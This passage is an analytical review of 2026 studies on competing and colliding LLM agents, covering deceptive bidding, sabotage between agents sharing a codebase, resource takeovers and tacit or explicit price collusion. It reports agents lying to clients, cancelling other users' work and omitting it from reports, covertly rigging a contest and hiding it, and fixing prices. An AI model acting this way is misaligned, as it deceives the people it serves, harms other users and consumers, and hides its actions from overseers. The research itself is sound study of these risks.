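These results suggest that agents may become more deceptive as they learn how to win, but they don't show that honest agents lose. Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their strategy to be more honest, and one of these, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contract. Yet about 40% of its statements contained deception, and it made more than five deceptive claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised their strategy without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honest agents need more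 intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, the agents told to be more honest were still too deceptive for a fair comparison.

When agents were guided to deceive, the strategies they developed transferred well to nine new contracts, and two models won all nine. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won only six. With so few contracts and only one strategy revision per agent, these results are weak support for the paper's claim that deception is "evolutionarily stable". That claim would require evidence that honest agents cannot displace deceptive ones over many rounds.

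Letting rivals cross-examine each other did little to stop the deception. When bidding included several rounds of discussion, in which agents could challenge each other's statements, 80–92% of contests still contained a falsehood. Neither the opponent nor the client could see an agent's private profile, so the opponent could point out contradictions but was unlikely to expose an agent that lied consistently about its experience.

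### Selection without any strategy

Competition can also change a population in which no agent is trying to win. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. They never learned the market's rules or their own results, and they had no memory.

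Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged one unit for each token of output. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had a modified copy of a highly profitable agent's instructions.

After 25 rounds, accuracy in the market with fines had risen from 37% to 94%. In the market with token charges, it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote out their calculations went bankrupt sooner despite being more accurate, so the instructions that survived were those that led to short answers.

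Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Random variation in the instructions was therefore not lowering accuracy, so the token charges must have caused the decline.

The experiment shows that a market can make its agents worse at something the market doesn't measure, even if no agent has bad intentions. A buyer who always picks the cheapest service could have the same effect without asking for poor work. The experiment measures accuracy, so it doesn't show that selection makes agents lie.

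### Agents among rivals

A competitive situation might make agents dishonest even without training or selection. Some evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which several agents, usually four, run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, sets its own prices, orders stock and pays a daily fee of $2. The agents can email and trade with one another, but the simulation scores each on its own profit.

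*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models and classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or attempted collusion. The instructions told agents to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct. All 20 simulations included at least one misaligned email, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

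About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes. The researchers could read a summary of the sender's reasoning for 131 of these emails, and none showed a plan to deceive. Reclassifying these emails as harmless would reduce the overall rate from 12.6% to 7.5%. However, the reasoning behind 69 seemingly harmless emails showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something. The reasoning summaries are also incomplete, so they may omit some intentions.

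Agents could often have checked their claims. For example, they could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against the bank records, and in 73% of these cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Better access to information alone would not have prevented these errors.

The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the agent a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high if the agent was low on stock. The first result holds up well across different methods of analysis, but the second weakens when other models classify the emails. More capable models, measured by their profits when operating alone, were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails.

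The same study compares 12 models operating alone and among rivals, but only on business results. Average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors. The drop is unsurprising because rivals share the same customers. An agent operating alone has no rivals to email, so the comparison can't show whether competition made agents less honest.

Agents also make misleading statements in other settings. In a simulated sustainability game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do next with what they then did. The statements were false 44% of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they had it. Some agents may have changed their plans after making a statement, but the 44% rate is still a reason not to attribute every false statement in a contest to competition.

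### When competition is worth using

Competition works best on jobs that are hard to do but easy to check. If a program can run the tests for a piece of code or verify a proof, many different attempts raise the chance of success, and a wrong answer gains nothing from being persuasive. The Navier–Stokes project worked this way, with groups of agents pursuing opposite answers. Even then, the check has to cover what the user wants, since code can pass weak tests and still be wrong.

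Rivals can also expose errors that a friendly colleague would let pass. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers in software teams generally approved work that passed the existing tests. An opponent that gains by finding a mistake has a reason to look harder, but it needs access to the evidence. In the bidding experiment, cross-examination would probably have worked better if each agent could have demanded records of the other's past projects.

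When checks are expensive, penalties can make occasional checks effective. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to the winning bidder, and an honest bid wins 10% of the time and a dishonest one 45%. Without checks, an honest bid is worth 10 on average and a dishonest one 45. If the client audits half of all winning bids, cancels any contract it finds was won by lying and imposes a fine *F*, a dishonest bid is worth 0.45 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × *F*), which is less than 10 once the fine exceeds about 56. This deters an agent that weighs up the consequences or whose training includes the fines, but not an agent that makes false claims out of carelessness.

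A designer can also check the winning output again with a judge that had no part in choosing it. With the noisy judge described earlier, the winner of ten attempts scores 2.18 on average, but a second, independent score would average 1.09, which is the winner's average true quality. A second judge that doesn't share the first one's flaw can also catch an exploit before the output reaches the user. If no such judge is available, generating a few attempts may be safer than generating fifty.

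## Conflict between agents that share a resource

A bidder in a contest gains only if its rivals lose. Agents that work for different people more often have mixed motives, meaning that their interests partly conflict but they would all do better by compromising than by fighting. The two assistants that shared a budget in the first section were in this position when both could finish if each did a slightly poorer job. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each agent faithful to its own user can't prevent conflict if the users want different things.

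Agents that share a resource may have no information about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes codebases where each programmer's coding agent by default receives only that programmer's request, even when two requests affect the same part of the program.

### A dilemma over a shared budget

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100 units, and each can plan a small job or a large one. An agent requests 50 units for a small job, which is worth 2 to the user if it gets all 50 and nothing otherwise. An agent requests 100 units for a large job, which is worth 3 if it gets at least 60, but only 1 if it gets 50. When the requests exceed the budget, the system divides the budget in proportion to them, so a large job gets 67 units against a small one and 50 against another large one. Each cell in the table shows agent 1's payoff,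 then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plans a small job | Agent 2 plans a large job |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plans a small job** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plans a large job** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 plans a small job, agent 1 gets 3 from a large job and 2 from a small one. If agent 2 plans a large job, agent 1 gets 1 from a large job and nothing from a small one. A large job is better for agent 1 either way, and the same is true for agent 2. So both plan large jobs and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both planned small ones. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma and the selfish choice defection.

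*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a game with these payoffs and on three similar games. In single-round games, the recent models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so defecting was the right answer. The results show that recent models can find the selfish choice, but not how they would behave with less selfish instructions.

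Cooperation became much more common when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to let the models propose and vote on binding contracts. The average score rose from 0.07 in the original games to 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the budget example, the agents could agree that whoever plans a large job gives 1.5 of its payoff to an agent that plans a small one. If the other agent plans a small job, a large job then yields 1.5 and a small job yields 2. If the other agent plans a large job, a small job yields 1.5 and a large job yields 1. A small job is therefore the better choice in both cases.

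Agents can also cooperate without contracts if they expect to meet again. Suppose there is always an 80% chance of another round, and each agent plans small jobs until the other plans a large one, after which it always plans large jobs. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 on average. Defecting at once is worth 3 in the first round and 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 afterwards, or 7 in total. But the models scored only 0.59 in repeated games, and no more than 0.32 when they changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record. Both arrangements make full cooperation a rational outcome in theory, but they don't rule out mutual defection.

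### One coordinator or one agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that do practical work for different users. Across 77 scenarios in four environments, it compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

In the computing-budget environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each leave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The researchers only indicate how important their jobs are by describing deadlines and consequences. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

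In the merge-queue environment, four users each want a software fix accepted before a deadline, but there is too little testing capacity for all of them. In the clinic, urgent patients need appointments on a day that is already full. The table compares the coordinator with teams that could communicate.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
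|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Without messages, the computing-budget teams scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators' scores show that dividing the budget well was hard even for an agent that knew every user's needs.

Some separate agents failed by asking for too much, as the payoff table above would suggest, but many did nothing at all. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not explain the whole decline. Teams in which fewer agents took part tended to score lower.

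Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Claude Sonnet 5 decided whether an agent had agreed, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgements.

Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. The score counts the total value of completed work, so stopping a minor job to make room for an important one raises the score. The user who lost the minor job might reasonably object, so a group score alone can't show whether agents treated one another's users acceptably.

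### When silent teams did better

In the clinic, each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents. To get an urgent patient seen in time, an agent has to give them a routine patient's slot, then rebook and notify the routine patient. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets an appointment by the deadline and the routine patient gets a new one.

Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not send messages and in 69.5% when they could. For Qwen3.8-max, the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Of the five models, only GPT-5.6-terra did clearly better with messages, by 3.2 percentage points. Agents that could not send messages still shared a calendar and patient notes. The computing-budget environment had no equivalent of the notes, which probably helps explain why being unable to send messages was so much more damaging there.

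Many failures occurred because agents were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents offered a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. In half the scenarios, the facts that showed a patient was urgent arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. The figure for Sonnet 5 teams was 47%, so missing information was a more serious problem for them.

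Three instructions raised the teams' success rates above the coordinator's. They told every agent to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information from another caller, such as a relative, and to make the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

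The instructions worked partly by settling in advance whose interests came first, and similar rules helped elsewhere. Merge-queue teams reached 97% with both Claude models when the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent announced which fix to drop. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. In the computing-budget environment, adding a lead instructed to rank jobs by value enabled teams of 4 and 8, but not teams of 16, to outperform the coordinator. These remedies require someone with the authority to rank the users' claims, such as a laboratory manager. Strangers who share a public codebase may have no such person.

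A lead made almost no difference in the fourth environment, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Someone nearly always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's context before the order went through in only 47–67% of runs. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs without changes, 45.5% succeeded. The success rate was 47.4% with a lead in charge of the order, and 73.1% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. The problem in this environment is mainly poor timing, which a better procedure can fix without changing anyone's incentives.

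### Taking a resource that is already in use

Agents may also take a resource from a task that is already running. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which an agent's assignment requires something another task is using, such as disk space, a locked file or a meeting room. In one case, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for a client meeting. It cancelled another team's recurring meeting, took the room and reported only that the booking was complete.

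Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and caused the existing task to fail in 44.5% of runs. Failure to notice the conflict doesn't explain most of these cases, since agents explicitly recognised it in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered anyway in 68.5% of those. Xie and colleagues also found that 31.9% of the final reports after successful takeovers mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

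Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the rate of successful takeovers only to 38.2%. The clinic's instructions may have worked better because following them helped an agent complete its assignment, while protecting an existing task often meant leaving that assignment unfinished. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what agents can do, for example with quotas and permissions that stop one user's agent from ending another user's work.

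Every case in the benchmark contains a conflict, so the 44.5% figure doesn't measure how often agents disrupt other work in normal use. The existing tasks were also ordinary programs and bookings that could not respond to the disruption.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested conflicts in which the other side can fight back. Three copies of the same Claude model had to convert one shared Python program, each into a different language. None was initially told about the others. Only one could complete its assignment, but all three users would suffer if the agents kept undoing one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

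With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, and their methods became more aggressive and deceptive as the conflict went on. Nobody had told them to attack. Each agent treated the others' changes as obstacles to its assignment, and when it tried to remove those obstacles, its actions seemed hostile to the others.

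Anthropic classified the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent stopped taking part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. But episodes that ended in a truce were not always peaceful, since in some Mythos 5 runs one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done.

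A similar conflict arose by accident during Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Agents were solving mathematics problems when a fault placed some of them in the same workspace, where they shared files and usage limits. Many stopped the other agents' programs and tried to protect their own. Some wrongly believed that a safety filter was shutting them down. Their instructions did not conflict, and they could all have finished if they had shared the workspace sensibly. Anthropic found only one such incident in its monitoring, but it shows that the 98% figure may not hold when agents misunderstand who or what is interfering with them.

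### A contest that the agents arranged

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by agreeing to a contest. They built versions of the program in the competing languages, compared how the versions performed and let the winner keep the codebase. In the example Anthropic describes, the agent assigned to use Rust won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions.

This was better than four hours of sabotage, and at least two of the three assignments had to fail anyway. However, the users had not agreed to let a contest decide. A company might prefer a slower language because its staff know it or because its other software uses it, and a speed test would not account for either reason. The choice of test also gave one side an advantage. The Rust agent's reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and that it took care to hide this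 from the others.

Unlike the tournaments in the previous section, this one had no designer or independent judge to choose a fair test. The agents could instead have stopped work, kept the original program intact and asked their users to decide. Anthropic counts both approaches as truces, so the 98% truce rate doesn't show how often the agents left the decision to people. Anthropic says more generally that the independence that lets agents resolve a problem also makes them harder to oversee.

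### Does greater capability reduce conflict?

More capable agents seem to be better both at reaching a compromise and at getting their way without one. Their training and the rules of the situation strongly affect which they do. The newest model reached truces far more often than the older ones, which is the best evidence that progress helps. But successive Claude models differ in training as well as ability, so greater ability may not explain the change. Anthropic treats cooperativeness as separate from other capabilities, and notes that its strongest models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

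Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that capability can make takeovers more effective. In the same software, the small Qwen3.5-9B deliberately interfered in 61.4% of runs and the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max in 70.2%. The difference in their rates of successful takeovers was larger, with 41.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. Yet Claude Sonnet 5, also a strong model, had the lowest rate of successful takeovers in the study, 25.2%.

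Differences between developers are large in simple games too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted a model's rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Across generations, cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's models and fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models. Larger models were often more cooperative than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano, and Anthropic's frontier models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for its cheaper ones.

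An agent that often cooperates may still stop when it knows a game is about to end. In games that players knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds but never in the last, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro could cooperate for most of a long project and then stop just before the deadline.

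Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the temptation to defect. Ten copies of a model had to exchange information to complete tasks, were told to maximise the group's revenue, and lost nothing by sharing. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers automated the requests for information, so that agents only had to respond, the two models did about equally badly, at 15% and 17%, so the original gap doesn't show that o3 was less willing to help. Across all eight models tested, general ability was almost unrelated to performance (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

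The title of *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) suggests a more general result than the paper's main experiment supports. Seven agents running very small models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with limited capacity. Populations of varied models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more. However, the simplest agents had a useful rule built in, because they acted at random at a rate Johnson had matched to the capacity. The experiment varied diversity and learning more than intelligence, though Johnson also cites a test in which larger commercial models did worse.

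The computing-budget results from Paliskara and colleagues show that a stronger model can improve a team without solving its conflicts. The Opus 5 team scored 18 points higher than the Sonnet 5 team, but the Opus 5 coordinator scored 32 points higher than the Sonnet 5 coordinator. Giving each user a separate agent therefore lowered the score by 34 points with Opus 5, compared with 20 points with Sonnet 5.

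## Collusion between agents meant to compete

Binding contracts and repeated meetings can help agents share a budget, but in a market, rival sellers can use them to stop undercutting one another and earn more at the buyers' expense. Agents may achieve the same result without a contract.

### Explicit agreement, tacit collusion and parallel pricing

Suppose three shops that sell the same kettle all raise its price from $20 to $25 in the same week. This is explicit collusion if they agreed on the increase by email. It is tacit collusion if they never communicated but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to answer a cut with deeper cuts. It is not collusion if the factory raised its wholesale price by $5 and each shop responded separately to the higher cost.

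Because the prices look the same in all three cases, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how sellers would react to a price cut. Two agents that both charge a high price form a cartel only if, when one undercuts, the other responds with cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. The distinction also matters legally, because competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover tacit collusion between programs.

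### Why repetition changes the price

The Bertrand game is an economic model of price competition in which sellers of an identical product set their prices at the same time and all the buyers go to the cheapest. Suppose each unit costs a seller 10 and buyers will pay up to 20. If everyone charges 20, a seller that drops to 19.99 takes the whole market. A rival can then take it back at 19.98. Even with only two sellers, this undercutting continues until the price is about 10, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss.

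If the sellers meet again tomorrow, a cut today may cost them future profits. Suppose *n* sellers charge the monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, and share that profit *M* equally in each round. If anyone undercuts, all of them charge cost forever after. The discount factor δ is the value a seller places on a unit of profit in the next round, compared with one now. Keeping to the high price is then worth

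(*M*/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts very slightly earns almost *M* once and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore holds if *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each receives a smaller share of the profit but could still take all of it by undercutting.

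This calculation assumes that the sellers have identical products, costs and discount factors, that any one of them could serve the whole market, and that no new seller can enter. It also assumes that they see every price before the next round and don't know which round will be the last. If they did know, nobody could punish a price cut in the last round, so everyone would cut then. That would remove the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If rivals take two rounds to notice a cut, the minimum discount factor rises to √(1 − 1/*n*), or 0.82 for three sellers.

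Software easily meets the patience requirement. A seller that changes its prices daily and discounts future profit by 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. But meeting it shows only that sellers could sustain a high price. Competitive pricing is also stable, and the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular set of sellers will reach (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*), so researchers need experiments to find out.

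### From petrol stations to language models

German petrol stations provided early evidence from a real market. Pricing algorithms raised their profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted one, according to research by Assad and colleagues cited in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

In a 2020 simulation, Calvano and colleagues found that programs using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, could learn to keep prices high and to punish price cuts for several rounds. But such programs need very long training, and other learning methods often behave differently. Bichler and colleagues paired seven learning methods in every combination in a market where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. After 10 million rounds, prices were in the competitive range in 25 of the 28 pairings.

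Language models need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run rival firms for 300 rounds. The firms' products differed slightly, so the competitive price was 1.47, above the cost of 1. The monopoly price was 1.92. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and could leave itself notes for later rounds. The agents could not send each other messages, and nobody told them that the rival was also a program.

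Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, with 21 runs for each, and prices rose above the competitive level under both. One prompt told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and it led to profits close to a monopoly's. The other mentioned that lowering a price usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices than the first. Agents given the first prompt also answered correctly when asked about this effect, so the wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

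Sellers can also raise prices by limiting supply. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents ran firms that chose how much to produce. The four largest, with 95% of the market, produced less than the competitive amount, while the smallest produced more. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier experiment with several products, found that agents divided the markets among themselves.

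### Sellers with and without a private channel

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game in which all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. Talking helps sellers collude because even patient sellers would otherwise have to guess which price the others have in mind.

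When Anthropic removed direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were, and sellers in a fully competitive Bertrand game also end up with identical prices, at cost. The evidence of collusion from the private channel is stronger because the agents wrote down what they were trying to do.

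In a similar test by Huang and colleagues, three sellers with a cost of 10 competed for ten rounds. They call the outcome tacit collusion, although the sellers could broadcast messages to one another. A run counted as collusion if prices trended upwards or the sale price stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to establish that the personality made the difference. The definition of collusion is also broad, since it would include a gradual rise from 10.50 to 12.

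### Auctions

Bidders can collude by keeping their bids low. Fish and colleagues tested for this with two agents that repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount, *v*, to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to *v*, leaving no profit. If both bid almost nothing, each wins half the time and earns about 0.5*v* on average.

One clause in the prompt accounted for nearly all of the agents' profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 0.115*v* on average, or 23% of what perfect collusion would bring, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.006*v*.

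*Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes an auction with five buyers and five sellers, in which the sellers can use a chat channel and a simulated chief executive presses them for higher margins. Each trader has only one lot per hour, so a seller cannot sell extra lots by undercutting the others. High prices in this auction are weak evidence of a cartel, because the sellers give up nothing by refusing to undercut.

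### An alliance over computing time

Agents can also collude over access to a resource. In the queueing experiment from the first section, Huang and colleagues split each job into a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and an agent that finished a stage could promote one other agent to the front of the queue. Agent A always went first, ahead of agents B and C. A promoted C in four of six trials and never promoted B, which was already next in line. C promoted A in four trials and once described the exchange as a way to "solidify a powerful alliance".

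When promotions were free, the alliance excluded B. Huang and colleagues classify this as a monopolisation failure, but the alliance completed two jobs, while the ordinary queue would have completed none. Without promotions, the three long stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours. No agent could have fitted its second stage into the remaining two hours or afforded to run it at the higher price.

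Charging $80 per promotion broke up the alliance once A had finished its job, because A had no reason to pay for C's second turn. No other agent completed its job. The fee reduced monopolisation as Huang and colleagues define it, but it also reduced the work completed.

### Is anyone punishing price cuts?

Fish and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that fear of retaliation keeps prices high. First, they rewound completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than it had originally. Second, agents tended to follow their rivals' prices down as well as up.

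However, the measured response to price cuts looks too weak to deter undercutting. With the prompt that led to the highest prices, a seller lowered its price by only about 10 cents for every dollar its rival's price had fallen in the previous round. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.66 would raise its profit from 33.8 to about 41 per round, and would still earn about 39 once its rival had finished gradually lowering its own price. The agents may therefore have been avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started, although a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than this average.

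When Fish and colleagues paired agents using the two prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned selling more at a lower price charged less and earned more than its rival. The rival lowered its price somewhat, but this did not remove the advantage.

Some agents may simply misjudge the market. *Sticky Collusion* reports a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, in the same kind of market. Prices settled near the monopoly level in three of five runs. In the other two they stayed above it, which left both sellers earning less than they could have.

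The researchers then continued the three collusive runs for ten more rounds each. Both prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original agents, but in only 9 of 30 when one agent was replaced by a fresh copy. The new agent opened near the maximum price mentioned in its instructions, which pushed prices above the collusive range. It had never dealt with its rival, so it can't have reached an understanding with it, and some of these high prices therefore came from the agents' initial guesses.

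*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* argues that collusion and misread demand call for different remedies. Trying to break up a cartel does little if the agents have misread demand, while better information about demand could help a real cartel find its best price. A direct test for collusion would be to force one seller to undercut the other and record whether the other's response makes the cut unprofitable.

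### Textbook examples and intent

A language model has probably been trained on text about price wars and cartels, so it may be imitating them when it plays a standard economic game. Fish and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest it could make the problem worse, since every new paper or court case about collusion may become training data. Keppo and colleagues argue that the source of the behaviour matters little for policy because consumers pay the higher price either way.

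That is right about the harm in a market where collusion occurs, but the source of the collusion matters for predicting where else it will occur. An agent that recognises a textbook game may behave differently in a shop with thousands of products and changing stock. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with prompts tuned for profit kept colluding in markets with different demand, but those markets were variations on the same game.

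None of the pricing experiments proves intent, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. A firm may still be responsible for what its agent does. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies that saying "the model did it" is not compliance.

### Varied rivals and more sellers

Real competitors usually differ in the model, data or instructions they use. Keppo and colleagues tested how much these differences matter, using a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They told "patient" agents to value long-term profit and "short-sighted" agents to value immediate profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

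| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, one with less data on rival prices | +7% | +42% |

Differences between sellers lowered prices with both models. But the fragility described in the title fits DeepSeek-R1 much better than GPT-5-mini, because the mismatched GPT-5-mini sellers still charged more than the best-matched DeepSeek-R1 sellers.

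DeepSeek-R1 agents set prices 36% above the competitive level when there were three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Impatience probably doesn't explain the decline, because the agents' discount factor of 0.95 would sustain collusion among as many as 20 sellers under the simple condition. That condition is only a rough guide here because the products were not identical, but the agents' explanations also suggest that they had trouble predicting one another. The private channel in Anthropic's game removed much of that difficulty, and agents there agreed on minimum prices in groups of up to eight.

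Pairing different kinds of program also disrupted collusion. Two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents settled on a high price after 195 rounds on average, but one paired with a Q-learning program never did so within 1,000 rounds. The agent kept its price steady to invite cooperation, but the Q-learning program did not respond. Pairing language models of different sizes did not disrupt collusion. The larger model set a high price, the smaller followed, and prices ended 21% above the competitive level.

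Sellers using the same model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of rival prices and chose a new price every round, even when the cheapest seller took the whole market. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it to win customers, yet both prices stayed above cost. An authority that inspected only the model and the prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

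### Warnings, penalties and new entrants

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the market and prompts from Fish and colleagues. The table gives the results for the prompt that led to higher prices. The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
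|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

A simulated regulator applied expected damages by tracking how much each seller had overcharged and deducting part of that amount from its profit. The deduction grew as prices rose. Agents saw only the lower profit, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. This shows that a penalty can work without the agent understanding it. But the regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate.

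The entrant was a third seller that set random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Adding it lowered prices more than the other remedies did, but it also took customers from the other two sellers, so ordinary competition explains some of the fall. A regulator can't easily create a new company for every market, though it can remove barriers that keep new sellers out. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it is based on seven runs per condition and one model.

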